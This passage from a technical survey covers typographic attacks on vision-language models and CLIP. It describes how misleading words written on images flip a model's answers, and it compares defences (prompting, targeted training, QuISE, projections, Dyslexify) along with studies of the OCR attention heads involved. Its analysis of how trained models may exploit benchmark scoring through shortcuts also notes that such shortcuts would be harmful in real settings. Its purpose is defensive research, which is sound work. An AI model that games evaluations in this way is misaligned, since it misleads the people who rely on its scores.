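A remedy has to reduce the effect of misleading text without making the model worse at reading text that matters. Waseda and colleagues compared one prompting method and two training methods on both criteria.

In the prompting method, the model first describes the colours, shapes and composition of the image in detail, then uses this description to answer the question. The first kind of training, called ignore-text training, used 16,000 object questions on images with misleading words. The second replaced half of these with text questions, also on images with misleading words, so the model had to read one piece of text and disregard another. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

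| Remedy | Object, clean | Object, misleading word | Text, clean | Text, misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 96.6 | 76.1 | 71.4 | 68.4 |
| Training to ignore text | 98.4 | 99.0 | 80.9 | 72.8 |
| Training on both kinds of question | 98.0 | 98.5 | 84.3 | 85.3 |

The step-by-step prompt recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on object questions, but it didn't help in every case, and Qwen3-VL-8B's score with misleading words fell from 72.4% to 64.0%. The prompt also lowered accuracy on ordinary text questions by 13 points. On DocVQA's scanned documents, it lowered the score from 94.4 to 56.7. The prompt steers the model towards visual features and away from text, so it isn't a fair test of step-by-step reasoning in general.

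Training to ignore text nearly eliminated the errors on object questions, but it also made the models worse at reading, which a test with only object questions would have missed. The damage varied greatly between models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 3.7 points on clean text questions, while LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 54.5% to 15.3%. After this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly chose "computer monitor" in the iMac photograph, but gave the same answer when asked for the monitor's name.

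Training on both kinds of question gave the best overall result. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on four other tests of reading text and diagrams fell only slightly, from 85.1 to 84.7. Some of the gains in other models probably have little to do with misleading words. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B's score on clean text questions rose from 65.5% to 81.3%, even though those images contain no added words. It may have learned to answer in the short form that the scoring expects.

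### Which part of the model has to change?

Waseda and colleagues also trained the image encoder and the language model separately on both kinds of question. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

| Part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained | Object, clean | Object, misleading word | Text, clean | Text, misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
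| Image encoder only | 96.9 | 62.3 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Language model only | 97.9 | 98.5 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| Both | 98.0 | 98.5 | 84.3 | 85.3 |

Training the language model alone gave nearly all of the benefit, while training the encoder alone didn't help. This makes sense because the encoder doesn't receive the question, so only the language model can determine whether the text is relevant.

The encoder result is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of Qwen's four scores didn't change, which suggests that the training barely altered the encoder's output. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, encoder training raised object accuracy with misleading words from 73.7% to 83.8% and lowered clean text accuracy from 49.5% to 41.7%. One would expect this trade-off if the encoder weakened written words for every question. The next section covers methods that change the encoder itself, such as Dyslexify.

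### Did the trained models learn to rule out the written word?

After training on both kinds of question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher on object questions with the closest misleading words (99.2%) than on clean photographs (98.0%). On 3,166 questions, that is roughly 25 mistakes compared with 63. If the model had only learned to ignore the added word, the two scores should be about equal.

The model may have learned to use the word as a clue. In RIO-Bench, the added word is always a wrong option. A model that reads "remote control" written across the photograph can rule out that option and choose among the other three. This is an inference from the scores, and Waseda and colleagues don't propose it.

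The order of the scores fits this explanation. Before training, the closest words lowered accuracy the most. After training, accuracy was 97.9% with the most distant words, 98.4% with the middle group and 99.2% with the closest. Ruling out the wrong answer the model is most likely to choose helps more than ruling out an absurd one it wouldn't have chosen anyway.

Results on Typo-D, an older benchmark that the training didn't use, support the same conclusion. Its questions have only two options, so ruling out the wrong option written in the image leaves the correct answer. The trained Qwen model scored 94.5% on clean images and 98.0% on images with misleading words. On the subset of complex questions, it scored 88.7% and 97.0%.

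But there are reasons to doubt it. The training included only the closest words and no clean images, so the model may do best on images like those it was trained on. The pattern also doesn't always hold. On Typo-D, the trained Llama model scored about the same with and without misleading words, and the trained LLaVA-1.5-13B scored much lower with them (62.5% compared with 85.8%).

RIO-Bench also has open-ended questions about which objects are in an image. The trained Qwen model improved on these too, from 26.0 to 53.9 when the images contained misleading words, so it learned more than how to eliminate a listed option. However, the scoring rewards answers that resemble a correct object and penalizes answers that resemble the added word. A model could therefore raise its score by never naming an object whose name appears in the image. This would be harmful in a shop, where a shelf labeled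 "bottle" usually holds bottles.

Testers could separate the explanations by adding the correct object's name to the photograph, so that "computer monitor" appears next to the monitor. A model that ignores the word should do as well as on the clean image, while a model that rules out options written in the image should do worse. As a second check, testers could add a word that isn't among the options, which leaves nothing to rule out.

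Training on text questions may have taught a similar shortcut. For these questions, the software drew every misleading word in white letters with a black outline, and the added word was never the answer. A model could learn to ignore all text that looks like this without judging whether it is relevant. The trained Qwen model did slightly better on text questions with an added word (85.3%) than without one (84.3%). Repeating the test with other lettering, or with words physically placed in the scene as in SCAM, would show whether the model can ignore those misleading words too.

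### Editing the text to suit the question

Training requires access to a model's weights, which users of commercial models don't have. Lu and colleagues developed QuISE, which changes the image instead. They first tested which changes to misleading text work best, using 600 images and two VLMs. Average accuracy was 57.1% with the misleading text and 88.9% without it. Changing the text's appearance, for instance by blurring or rotating it, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Removing the text or changing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%.

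QuISE builds on this result. For the question about the van, it would work as follows:

1. The model lists the text that it can read in the image, and an OCR program locates each piece.
2. The model picks out any text that might influence its answer to this question, such as "Redline Couriers".
3. Software makes two edited copies of the image. In each, it replaces that text with a different word that has nothing to do with the question or the picture.
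4. The model answers the question for both copies. If the two answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer to the original image.

The agreement rule protects text the model needs. If the question were "Which company owns the van?", the two copies would show different words and probably produce different answers, so QuISE would keep the original.

Across three sets of misleading images and four VLMs, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the mistakes caused by the misleading text and turned 0.5% to 1.1% of correct answers into wrong ones. A prompt that told the model to look for suspicious text before answering corrected 18.8% to 29.2% of the mistakes and turned 2.3% to 13.0% of correct answers into wrong ones. QuISE's advantage was smaller for the strongest model on easier images. With GPT-4.1-mini, the prompt did slightly better than QuISE on one set of misleading scenes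 (93.4% compared with 92.4%).

The low rate of spoiled answers applies only to images with misleading text. On ordinary questions that require reading, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only 80.5% of its usual score with QuISE, and 40.5% when it used a single edited copy without the agreement rule. Even with the rule, the model can give the same wrong answer for two edited copies, for instance if it guesses a brand from the shape of the bottle after the name has been removed. QuISE caused no loss of accuracy on three tests of recognising aircraft, food and other objects, which required no reading.

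Training on both kinds of question harmed reading far less. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on RIO-Bench's clean text questions fell only from 84.6 to 84.3. Those questions come from TextVQA, one of the two datasets that Lu and colleagues used, but the comparison is rough because the training also used TextVQA photographs. QuISE is also slower, since it needs several calls to the model for each question. It makes most sense for someone who can't retrain the model and mainly asks about objects, but it reduces reading accuracy too much for someone who mostly asks about documents.

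### When unmentioned text should change the answer

Waseda and colleagues introduce selective text use with a driving example. The user asks, "Can this car proceed?", and the model has to decide whether the text in the scene matters. RIO-Bench's questions instead ask the model either to name an object or to read something, so the wording usually reveals whether the text is relevant. A model could do well by learning to ignore text when asked to name an object and to use it when asked to read.

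That rule fails when a user asks whether the van may stay parked beside a "No parking" sign. A tester can cover such cases by adding pairs of photographs with and without the sign, and counting an unchanged answer as a failure. If the van's lettering appears in both photographs, the model has to use the sign and ignore the lettering.

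## How an image encoder represents written words

The image encoder in most VLMs doesn't receive the question, so its vectors for the photograph of the van have to represent both the paint and the company name. How well the vectors separate the two depends on the encoder's training. Many encoders use the same training method as CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021.

### How CLIP learns from captions

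CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into one vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into another. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. During training, the cosine similarity of the two vectors measures how well a picture and a caption match. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

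Each training step takes N images and their N captions and computes the similarity of all N × N pairings. It then turns the similarities into probabilities. For image i and caption j, with similarity s(i, j), the probability is

p(j | i) = exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ)

where τ is a learned number that sets how much small differences in similarity matter. Training raises the probability of each image's real caption, and does the same in the other direction for each caption's real image. With N = 32,768, a step contains about 1.07 billion pairings, of which only 32,768 are real.

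Suppose one image in the batch shows a bowl of apples and another shows a market sign that says "APPLES". Both probably have captions that mention apples, so both image vectors need to be close to the text vectors for such captions. Recording whether "apple" came from the fruit or the letters doesn't help the encoder match images to captions unless the captions make that distinction. Reading also helps directly when a caption repeats words from its image. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) calls these captions *parrot captions*.

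CLIP classifies a new picture by comparing the picture's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of a radio", and choosing the closest. A picture of an apple with "radio" written on it contains evidence for both phrases. CLIP has no later stage that receives a question and could rule out one of the phrases.

### Multimodal neurons and the first typographic attacks

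Radford was the first to notice that CLIP was learning to read. When his colleagues found that it also used the text in images to classify them, he suggested trying to fool it with misleading words. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe the results in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" first examines individual neurons in CLIP, each of which produces one of the numbers in a layer's output. It identifies what a neuron responds to from the images that gave it the highest values. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings, and to images of the word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The paper calls these multimodal neurons. By comparison, a person-detecting neuron in an older image classifier responded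 to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons rather than one neuron each.

Goh and colleagues put paper labels on everyday objects, including an apple, and found that a wrong label often changed CLIP's classification. For a larger test, they used software to write a short text eight times across each of 1,000 photographs. "Trash" made CLIP classify 95.4% of the photographs as "waste container", and "shark" made it classify 62.2% as "great white shark". "Meow" led to "Siamese cat" for 46.5%, and "$$$" led to "piggy bank" for 36.4%.

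The last two results are the most informative, because neither text names the category. An encoder that only matched spellings would be unlikely to connect "meow" with a cat. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the work, describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$", which would explain why the model classified a dog with dollar signs on it as a piggy bank. The percentages are less informative about ordinary labels, since Goh and colleagues searched for texts that worked well and repeated each one eight times.

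### Separating what is written from what is shown

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) found in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* that CLIP's image encoder only partly mixes written words with the things they name. It may therefore be possible to remove one without the other, even if a single neuron responds to both a spider and the word "spider". They had the image encoder match ImageNet photographs with images of the written category names, without using the text encoder. It chose the right name for 10.58% of the photographs, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories and 56.72% when CLIP used typed names. CLIP could also match images of nonsense strings with the same strings in typed form, so the image encoder's vectors must contain information about letters as well as meanings.

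Materzyńska and colleagues tried to isolate that information with a projection, a learned matrix W that keeps some directions in CLIP's 512-number vector and discards the rest. For example, a projection can drop the height from a position in a room and keep only the location on the floor. During training, a penalty of ‖I − WWᵀ‖ kept the chosen directions at right angles to one another, so that the projection would distort the original vector as little as possible.

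They trained the projections on ImageNet photographs overlaid with random words, half of them nonsense. They trained the "forget to spell" projection, which keeps 256 directions, to move a photograph with a word on it closer to the clean photograph and its category name, and away from the written word. They trained the "learn to spell" projection, which keeps 64 directions, to do the opposite. The table shows the percentage of correct matches.

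| Task | Original CLIP | Forget to spell | Learn to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify ordinary photographs | 56.72 | 50.37 | 0.19 |
| Classify photographs with a word drawn on them | 33.04 | 40.62 | 0.13 |
| Match an image of a real word with the typed word | 76.27 | 1.39 | 91.89 |

On 180 real photographs of objects with misleading handwritten labels, the "forget to spell" projection raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. But it removed nearly all of CLIP's ability to read and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 6.35 points. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy by 7.58 points on photographs with a word drawn on them, so it would improve overall accuracy only if at least about 46% of the photographs had such words. Some of the loss may come simply from discarding half of the directions. Text on a package or shop front can also help identify what a photograph shows, and the projection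 removes that information.

### Dyslexify

The projections act on CLIP's final vector. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that add information about the written word to that vector. The encoders they studied are transformers that process an extra vector, the class token, alongside the patch vectors. Attention heads copy information from the patches into the class token, and its final version represents the whole image.

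Hufe and colleagues wrote misleading words on photographs, then trained simple classifiers to identify either the object or the word from the class token after each layer. Object accuracy rose gradually through the network, while word accuracy stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half, and exceeded 99% at the last layer of every encoder they tested.

Dyslexify then finds the heads responsible and ablates them:

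1. Software adds text near the bottom of 10,000 photographs that contain little text of their own, so the experimenters know which patches contain words.
2. Each head gets a score for the share of its attention that falls on those patches. Only attention from the class token to the patches counts. If a head puts 0.40 of the class token's attention on the class token itself, 0.45 on text patches and 0.15 on other patches, its score for that image is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Adding up the scores over all images gives the head's total.
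3. Starting with the highest total, the software ablates one more head and measures accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, and on a copy with misleading words.
4. If accuracy on the copy doesn't improve, the software restores the head and tries the next. Otherwise the head stays ablated, provided that the total loss on ordinary photographs is below one percentage point. The search ends when a head would exceed that limit or after ten failures in a row.

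The heads with exceptionally high scores all lie in the second half of the network, and the classifier's accuracy for words jumps only after the layers that contain these heads. The heads also help cause the errors. Misleading words had less effect when Hufe and colleagues made the selected heads attend more to the class token and less to the patches, and more effect when they did the reverse.

The table lists five CLIP encoders from smallest to largest, with their accuracy in per cent before and after ablation. The blurring column is for comparison. There, an OCR program finds the text and software blurs it, leaving the encoder unchanged.

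| Encoder | Heads ablated | Misleading words | Misleading words, blurred instead | Ordinary photographs | Reading single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
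| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

The largest improvement was 22.06 points, for ViT-G, and no encoder lost as much as one point on ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs. Losses were sometimes larger on other tasks, such as 1.74 points for ViT-L on identifying types of aircraft. Accuracy also rose by 11.9 to 16.6 points on 1,000 photographs with handwritten notes, so the benefit isn't limited to text added by software.

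Blurring did better than Dyslexify for every encoder and barely affected ordinary photographs. But it requires running OCR on every image, while Dyslexify adds no work after the initial search. Dyslexify is more useful as evidence about the encoder because it shows that a small number of heads carry much of the misleading text into the class token. They don't carry all of it, since even ViT-B, which had the largest loss, could still read some words.

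### Misleading words on medical images

Hufe and colleagues also tested WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, by adding misleading words to the images. On the Melanoma dataset, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 62.1%. With Dyslexify, accuracy was 81.4% on the altered images and 84.4% on the originals.

Results on the other datasets were less impressive. On HAM10k, which has seven diagnoses, misleading words lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5%, and Dyslexify raised it only to 24.4%. On ISIC2019, misleading words lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 55.2%, and Dyslexify raised it to 70.9%. This is a weaker test because Hufe and colleagues had used ISIC2019 to choose the heads. These results don't measure how often real clinical photographs contain misleading words.

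Some medical images also contain useful text. X-rays often have an "R" to mark the patient's right side, and a model that needs to know the side could do worse if it couldn't read the letter. Hufe and colleagues recommend their altered encoders only where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text. They caution that the method may not work for VLMs.

### Do the findings carry over to VLMs?

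Dyslexify keeps text out of the class token, but VLMs such as LLaVA also use the patch vectors. Its ablation leaves the heads' contributions to those vectors in place, so the language model could still read the letters from them. Removing the text from the patch vectors too would leave the VLM unable to read.

Newer VLMs, such as Qwen3-VL, often use SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. Like CLIP, it learns by matching images with captions, but it is trained to classify each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch, rather than to pick the right caption from a batch. Versions of SigLIP 2 fill the first nine places in an October 2026 ranking of encoders for VLMs, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). SigLIP's training can still favor similar representations for a written word and a picture of what it names, since captions can describe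 either. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, notes that SigLIP remains vulnerable to typographic attacks.

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the closest repetition of Dyslexify in current VLMs. It scores attention heads by where they attend and what information they copy from there. In five CLIP encoders, reducing the influence of the selected heads raised accuracy on the photographs with handwritten notes by 12.4 to 22.8 points. Liu, Ye and colleagues then ablated similar heads for all patch vectors in the encoders of seven Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 models, and tested the models on RIO-Bench's object questions with misleading words.

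The gains ranged from 0.01 to 1.73 points and averaged about one. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, rose from 70.11% to 71.69%. These gains are far smaller than those in CLIP, or those Waseda and colleagues got by training the language model, though Liu and colleagues call them substantial.

There are several possible reasons for the difference. Many VLM encoders have no class token, so Liu and colleagues scored heads by the attention from the first patch, in the top left corner, which may not collect information as a class token does. They also searched only the last fifth of the encoder's layers. In Qwen3-VL, some of the text may bypass the ablated heads through the second path from the encoder's intermediate levels. Finally, a patch that contains a letter already has information about the letter's shape before any head copies that information elsewhere.

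A reading test would help narrow this down. If the ablated models read as well as before, the ablation probably missed most of the text. If they read much worse but still gave the misleading answers, the remaining traces of text must be enough to influence the language model. Liu and colleagues report a change of −0.3 to +0.6 points on clean object questions, but that result can't show which explanation is right.

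There is less evidence that the other findings hold for current VLMs. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in CLIP, and Materzyńska and colleagues tested their projections only on CLIP. SigLIP is trained in a similar way, so it could plausibly have similar features, but a VLM's developers may train the encoder further on documents and screenshots, which could change how it represents text.

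### Giving the encoder the question

An image encoder that receives the question can read the text in an image for some questions and not for others. Mao, Lin and Chu (2026), in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, trained SigLIP and SigLIP 2 encoders to take an instruction along with the image. A text encoder turns the instruction into a vector, and a small added layer passes it to the image encoder. Training brings the resulting image vector close to the text vector for the correct answer. Mao and colleagues used about 16.4 million combinations of image, question and answer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the questions and answers.

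In one example, an apple has an "iPod" label. The encoder's attention concentrates on the label when the instruction is about the text, and on the apple when it is about the fruit. Attention maps don't prove that the final vector excludes the other content, but the instruction clearly affects the result. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, an encoder trained with specific questions scored 67.4%, compared with 13.1% for one always trained with the neutral instruction "Caption the image".

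This encoder picks the closest answer from a list instead of writing one, so the experiment doesn't show how well a complete VLM would work with it. Such a VLM would also have to process the image again for each new question, whereas one with an ordinary encoder can process it once and reuse the vectors.

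## Finding the attention heads that carry written words to the output

Since an ordinary image encoder doesn't receive the question, the language model has to find the right word among the visual tokens and copy it to the position where it generates the answer. Attention heads do this copying, but a model can have more than a thousand of them, and most do something else. Researchers have found ways to identify the heads that matter for reading, but they disagree about whether those heads form a separate reading system or are the ones that already copy typed text.

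### Scoring a head on a four-digit number

Baek and colleagues hide a short answer in a long text, render the text as images, and record where each head puts its attention while the model writes the answer:

1. Put a sentence such as "the passkey is 4829" into a long text and render it as images. Each question in their tests came with 2 to 12 images.
2. Record a box around each character of the answer. If the software resizes the image, scale the boxes by the same factor.
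3. Mark every patch that overlaps a box enough. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) has to exceed 0.1.
4. Ask for the number. For each token the model writes, note which position in the input gets the head's largest attention weight.
5. Count a hit if the token belongs to the correct answer and that position is a marked patch. The head's OCR score is its hits divided by the number of tokens in the answer.

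Suppose the model correctly writes 4829, one digit per token, and each digit sits in its own patch. The table follows one invented head.

| Digit written | Position with the largest weight | Any patch of the answer counts | Only the digit's own patch counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Patch with the 4 | Hit | Hit |
| 8 | Patch with the 8 | Hit | Hit |
| 2 | Patch with the 8 | Hit | Miss |
| 9 | First token of the input | Miss | Miss |

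Baek and colleagues' rule gives a score of 3/4 = 0.75, because it counts the patch with the 8 as part of the answer even when the model is writing the 2. The next study uses a stricter rule, which gives 2/4 = 0.50. The last row is a common case, since many heads put a large weight on the first token when they have nothing useful to copy. This can hide a smaller weight on the right patch.

A head counts as an OCR head if it scores above 0.1 in at least 120 of 1,200 trials and averages above 0.1 over all of them. For four-digit numbers, an average of 0.1 is only 0.4 hits per number, so the group includes heads that contribute occasionally as well as heads that follow every digit.

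The overlap rule in step 3 works for letters about the size of a patch. A 7 by 10 pixel digit inside a 14 by 14 pixel patch has an overlap of 70/196 = 0.36. But a patch inside a headline digit's 60 by 80 pixel box has an overlap of only 196/4,800 = 0.04, so the rule marks no patches. For large lettering, testers should mark patches by the share of the patch that the letter's box covers.

Researchers first used a similar score for retrieval heads in text-only language models. The input is typed text, and a head gets a hit when its largest attention weight falls on the same token that the model is writing.

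### What happens without the OCR heads

Baek and colleagues then ablated the 20 highest-scoring heads of each kind in Qwen2-VL-7B and gave the model two tests with document images and two with typed passages. The test scores measure word overlap with the correct answer.

| Heads ablated | DocVQA (images) | Multi-page DocVQA (images) | Natural Questions (typed) | HotpotQA (typed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
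| None | 76.3 | 69.1 | 58.0 | 49.6 |
| 20 OCR heads | 59.7 | 47.7 | 56.8 | 47.5 |
| 20 retrieval heads | 67.1 | 62.4 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| 20 random heads | 75.1 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 48.9 |

Disabling the OCR heads did the most damage to reading text in images and hardly affected typed questions. Disabling the retrieval heads hurt typed questions most and image reading less, though it still lowered the DocVQA score by 9.2 points, far more than disabling random heads did. The damage from disabling OCR heads appeared rather suddenly. With 10 of them disabled, the DocVQA score was still 73.9, about the same as with 10 random heads disabled.

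In InternVL2-8B, the separation between OCR heads and retrieval heads was cleaner on images. Ablating OCR heads lowered the DocVQA score from 39.1 to 24.2, while ablating retrieval heads left it at 38.2, as good as the random control. Results on typed text were mixed. Ablating retrieval heads lowered the HotpotQA score from 35.8 to 25.7 but left Natural Questions at 58.9, slightly above its normal score.

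Baek and colleagues conclude that OCR heads and retrieval heads are distinct groups that have few members in common and behave differently. An OCR head that is active for one character of an answer tends to be active for the others, whereas a retrieval head is often active for only some of them. OCR heads also respond to the shapes of characters. The five most active heads for "1" and the five for "i" have four in common, and the top five for "9", "g" and "q" have three in common.

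One of their results fits the conclusion less well. When Qwen2-VL-7B reasoned in writing about book covers, its top 10 OCR heads averaged 0.40 on the OCR score and 0.01 on the retrieval score. Its top 10 retrieval heads averaged 0.47 on the retrieval score, but also 0.29 on the OCR score, nearly three times the threshold. So the best OCR heads seem to specialise in images, while the best retrieval heads seem to copy from both images and typed text.

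### The case for shared heads

A year later, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had models transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas instead of finding one number, and they counted a hit only when a head's largest attention weight fell on the patches showing the characters the model was writing. They also used typed text to identify retrieval heads. The table shows how many heads were in the top 20 of both lists.

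| Model | Plain text | Tables | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 15 | 15 | 13 |

The average is 14.7 out of 20, or 73.3%. Two random sets of 20 from these models would have about one head in common.

In Qwen2-VL-2B, removing the retrieval heads damaged the model's reading of text in images, and removing the OCR heads damaged its retrieval from typed text. Without the top 20 retrieval heads, the edit distance of its transcripts rose from 0.11 to 0.62, and its score on tables fell from 0.67 to 0.16. Without the top 20 OCR heads, the share of words it retrieved correctly from typed text fell from 91% to between 25% and 40%, depending on which of the three tasks was used to identify the heads.

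This evidence is weaker than it looks because the lists overlap so much. Ablating the top 20 retrieval heads of Qwen2-VL-2B also ablates 13 to 17 of its top 20 OCR heads. Damage to both tasks confirms that the shared heads matter for both, but it can't show whether the few heads on only one list have a separate function.

The results are less clear-cut in the newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Ablating its top 20 OCR heads didn't reduce typed retrieval. Huangfu and colleagues then ablated 27 heads, to match the 6% they had removed from the older model. Typed retrieval fell from 100% to 41% without the heads for tables and to 34% without those for formulas, but only to 97% without those for plain text. Removing 27 retrieval heads raised the edit distance for plain text from 0.012 to 0.166. So reading plain text depended on the retrieval heads, but typed retrieval barely depended on the heads for plain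 text. Qwen2-VL-7B shows the same asymmetry.

Huangfu and colleagues also trained both models on 12,000 OCR examples. Afterwards, 17 to 20 of the top 20 OCR heads for each task were the same as before, although some had become more important and others less. They infer that a model becomes an OCR specialist by adjusting heads it already has. That holds for this training, but it was short and began with models that could already read. Qwen3-VL-2B's edit distance on plain text didn't improve (0.0155 before and 0.0168 after), so there was little reason for new reading heads to develop. Studying a model that learned to read from scratch would better test where the heads come from.

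### Swapping what a head copies

An attention weight determines how much a head takes from a position, and a vector called the value determines what it takes. Ablation removes both. Huangfu and colleagues used a test called value patching, which changes only the value.

In one example, image A reads "Sample 007 Score = 3", and image B is identical except that the 3 is an 8. The test proceeds as follows:

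1. Run the model on both images up to the point where it is about to write the last digit, and store each head's weights and values.
2. In the heads that appear on both lists, keep the weights from image A. Replace the values at the patches with the digit by those from image B, and keep all other values from A.
3. Let the rest of the model run normally on image A, and measure how far its preference moves from 3 towards 8.

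The measurement uses logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns those scores into probabilities. In this example, the logit for 8 minus the logit for 3 rose from −11.875 to −6.750, a shift of 5.125. The odds of the model writing 8 instead of 3 rose from about 1 in 144,000 to about 1 in 850.

One control made the same replacement in random heads from the same layers. The other used the shared heads but replaced the values at patches far from the digit. The table shows the average shifts for Qwen2-VL-2B.

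| Task | Image pairs | Shared heads, patches with the character | Random heads, same patches | Shared heads, distant patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 184 | 4.476 | 0.658 | 0.004 |
| Tables | 105 | 2.425 | 0.812 | −0.003 |
| Formulas | 128 | 2.498 | 0.168 | −0.003 |

In every pair, the replacement shifted the model towards the other image's character, so the shared heads carry information about which character is in the image. But the replacement never changed the token the model wrote, because other heads and later layers still carried information about the original character and outweighed the shared heads.

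The second control is less demanding than it sounds. Huangfu and colleagues chose heads that put their largest weight on the character being written. If a distant patch has a weight near zero, replacing its value can't change much. The two images are also identical there, so there is little difference to copy. A harder control would use distant patches where the head's weight and the difference between the images are about as large as they are at the character.

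The test also gives little evidence about whether the model uses the same process to read text in images and to copy typed text, because Huangfu and colleagues patched only images. They could also have replaced the value of a typed 3 with that of a typed 8 and compared how much each head contributed with typed text and with images.

### How much do the studies disagree?

The 73.3% overlap and the similarity of 0.347 are different measures. Baek and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of 20 heads have 15 (75%) in common, they contain 25 different heads, so their similarity is 15/25 = 0.60. This is still well above 0.347 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 for InternVL2-8B.

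But a top-20 list always has 20 heads, while Baek and colleagues included every head above a threshold. Huangfu and colleagues also report how many heads passed a threshold and how many of those were shared, which allows a closer comparison.

| Model | Rule for choosing heads | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (Baek) | Score above 0.1 | 0.35 |
| InternVL2-8B (Baek) | Score above 0.1 | 0.13 |
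| Qwen2-VL-2B (Huangfu) | Top 20 | 0.48 text, 0.74 tables, 0.60 formulas |
| Qwen2-VL-2B (Huangfu) | Score above 0.1 | 0.38 text, 0.47 tables, 0.19 formulas |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (Huangfu) | Top 20 | 0.60 text, 0.60 tables, 0.48 formulas |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (Huangfu) | Score above 0.1 | 0.54 text, 0.65 tables, 0.45 formulas |

With a threshold, the similarity for plain text in Qwen2-VL-2B is 0.38, close to the 0.35 that Baek and colleagues found in the larger model of the same family. One team treats such a value as proof of distinct groups, while the other argues for a shared mechanism even though its own data produce a similar value.

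The similarity is low in both studies because the sets differ in size. In Qwen2-VL-2B, 13 heads passed the threshold for plain text and 31 passed it for typed retrieval. Twelve of the 13 were also among the 31, but the similarity is only 12/32 = 0.38. In the study by Baek and colleagues, the OCR set was 91% larger on average. If that ratio holds for Qwen2-VL-7B, there are 191 OCR heads for every 100 retrieval heads, and a similarity of 0.347 means that about 75 of those 100 are also OCR heads. This is a rough estimate, since the 91% is an average over models, but it is close to the 73.3% that appears to contradict the low similarity. The same calculation for InternVL2-8B gives about 34 of 100, so the groups seem more separate there.

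What remains in dispute is the large number of OCR heads in the bigger models that don't copy typed text. There are several possible reasons why Huangfu and colleagues found so few:

- **Scoring.** Baek and colleagues accept any patch of the answer, so a head that only finds the general area of the number can pass.
- **Task.** Finding a passkey in up to 12 images involves searching, whereas someone transcribing a page mostly needs the next word. Some heads may help only with the search.
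- **Size.** The models with 2 billion parameters have fewer heads, which may leave less room for specialists.

The ablation results also conflict, and different measures of similarity can't explain why. Removing 20 OCR heads barely affected Qwen2-VL-7B's answers to typed questions, but it cut Qwen2-VL-2B's typed retrieval by more than half. The number of heads may explain part of this, because 20 heads are a smaller share of the larger model, and Qwen3-VL-2B was also unharmed until Huangfu and colleagues removed more. The typed tests also differ, because a model can answer some of the Natural Questions from memory but has to copy a passkey from the text.

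A third study suggests that models use many of the same heads for typed text and text in images, at least when searching for a fact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, hid a fact in a long document, either as typed text or as an image of the same text. They scored each head by the total attention from the question to the fact, minus the attention the fact got when the question was just "N/A". Across six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on average 79% of the top 5% of heads for typed text were also in the top 5% for rendered text (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.65). The average overlap between the top heads for typed text and those for pictures was 51%.

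These models are at least as large as the ones Baek and colleagues used, so size alone probably isn't the reason for the separate groups. But this score measures which heads connect a question to its evidence, not what happens as the model writes each character, which is where the specialists in Qwen2-VL-7B appeared.

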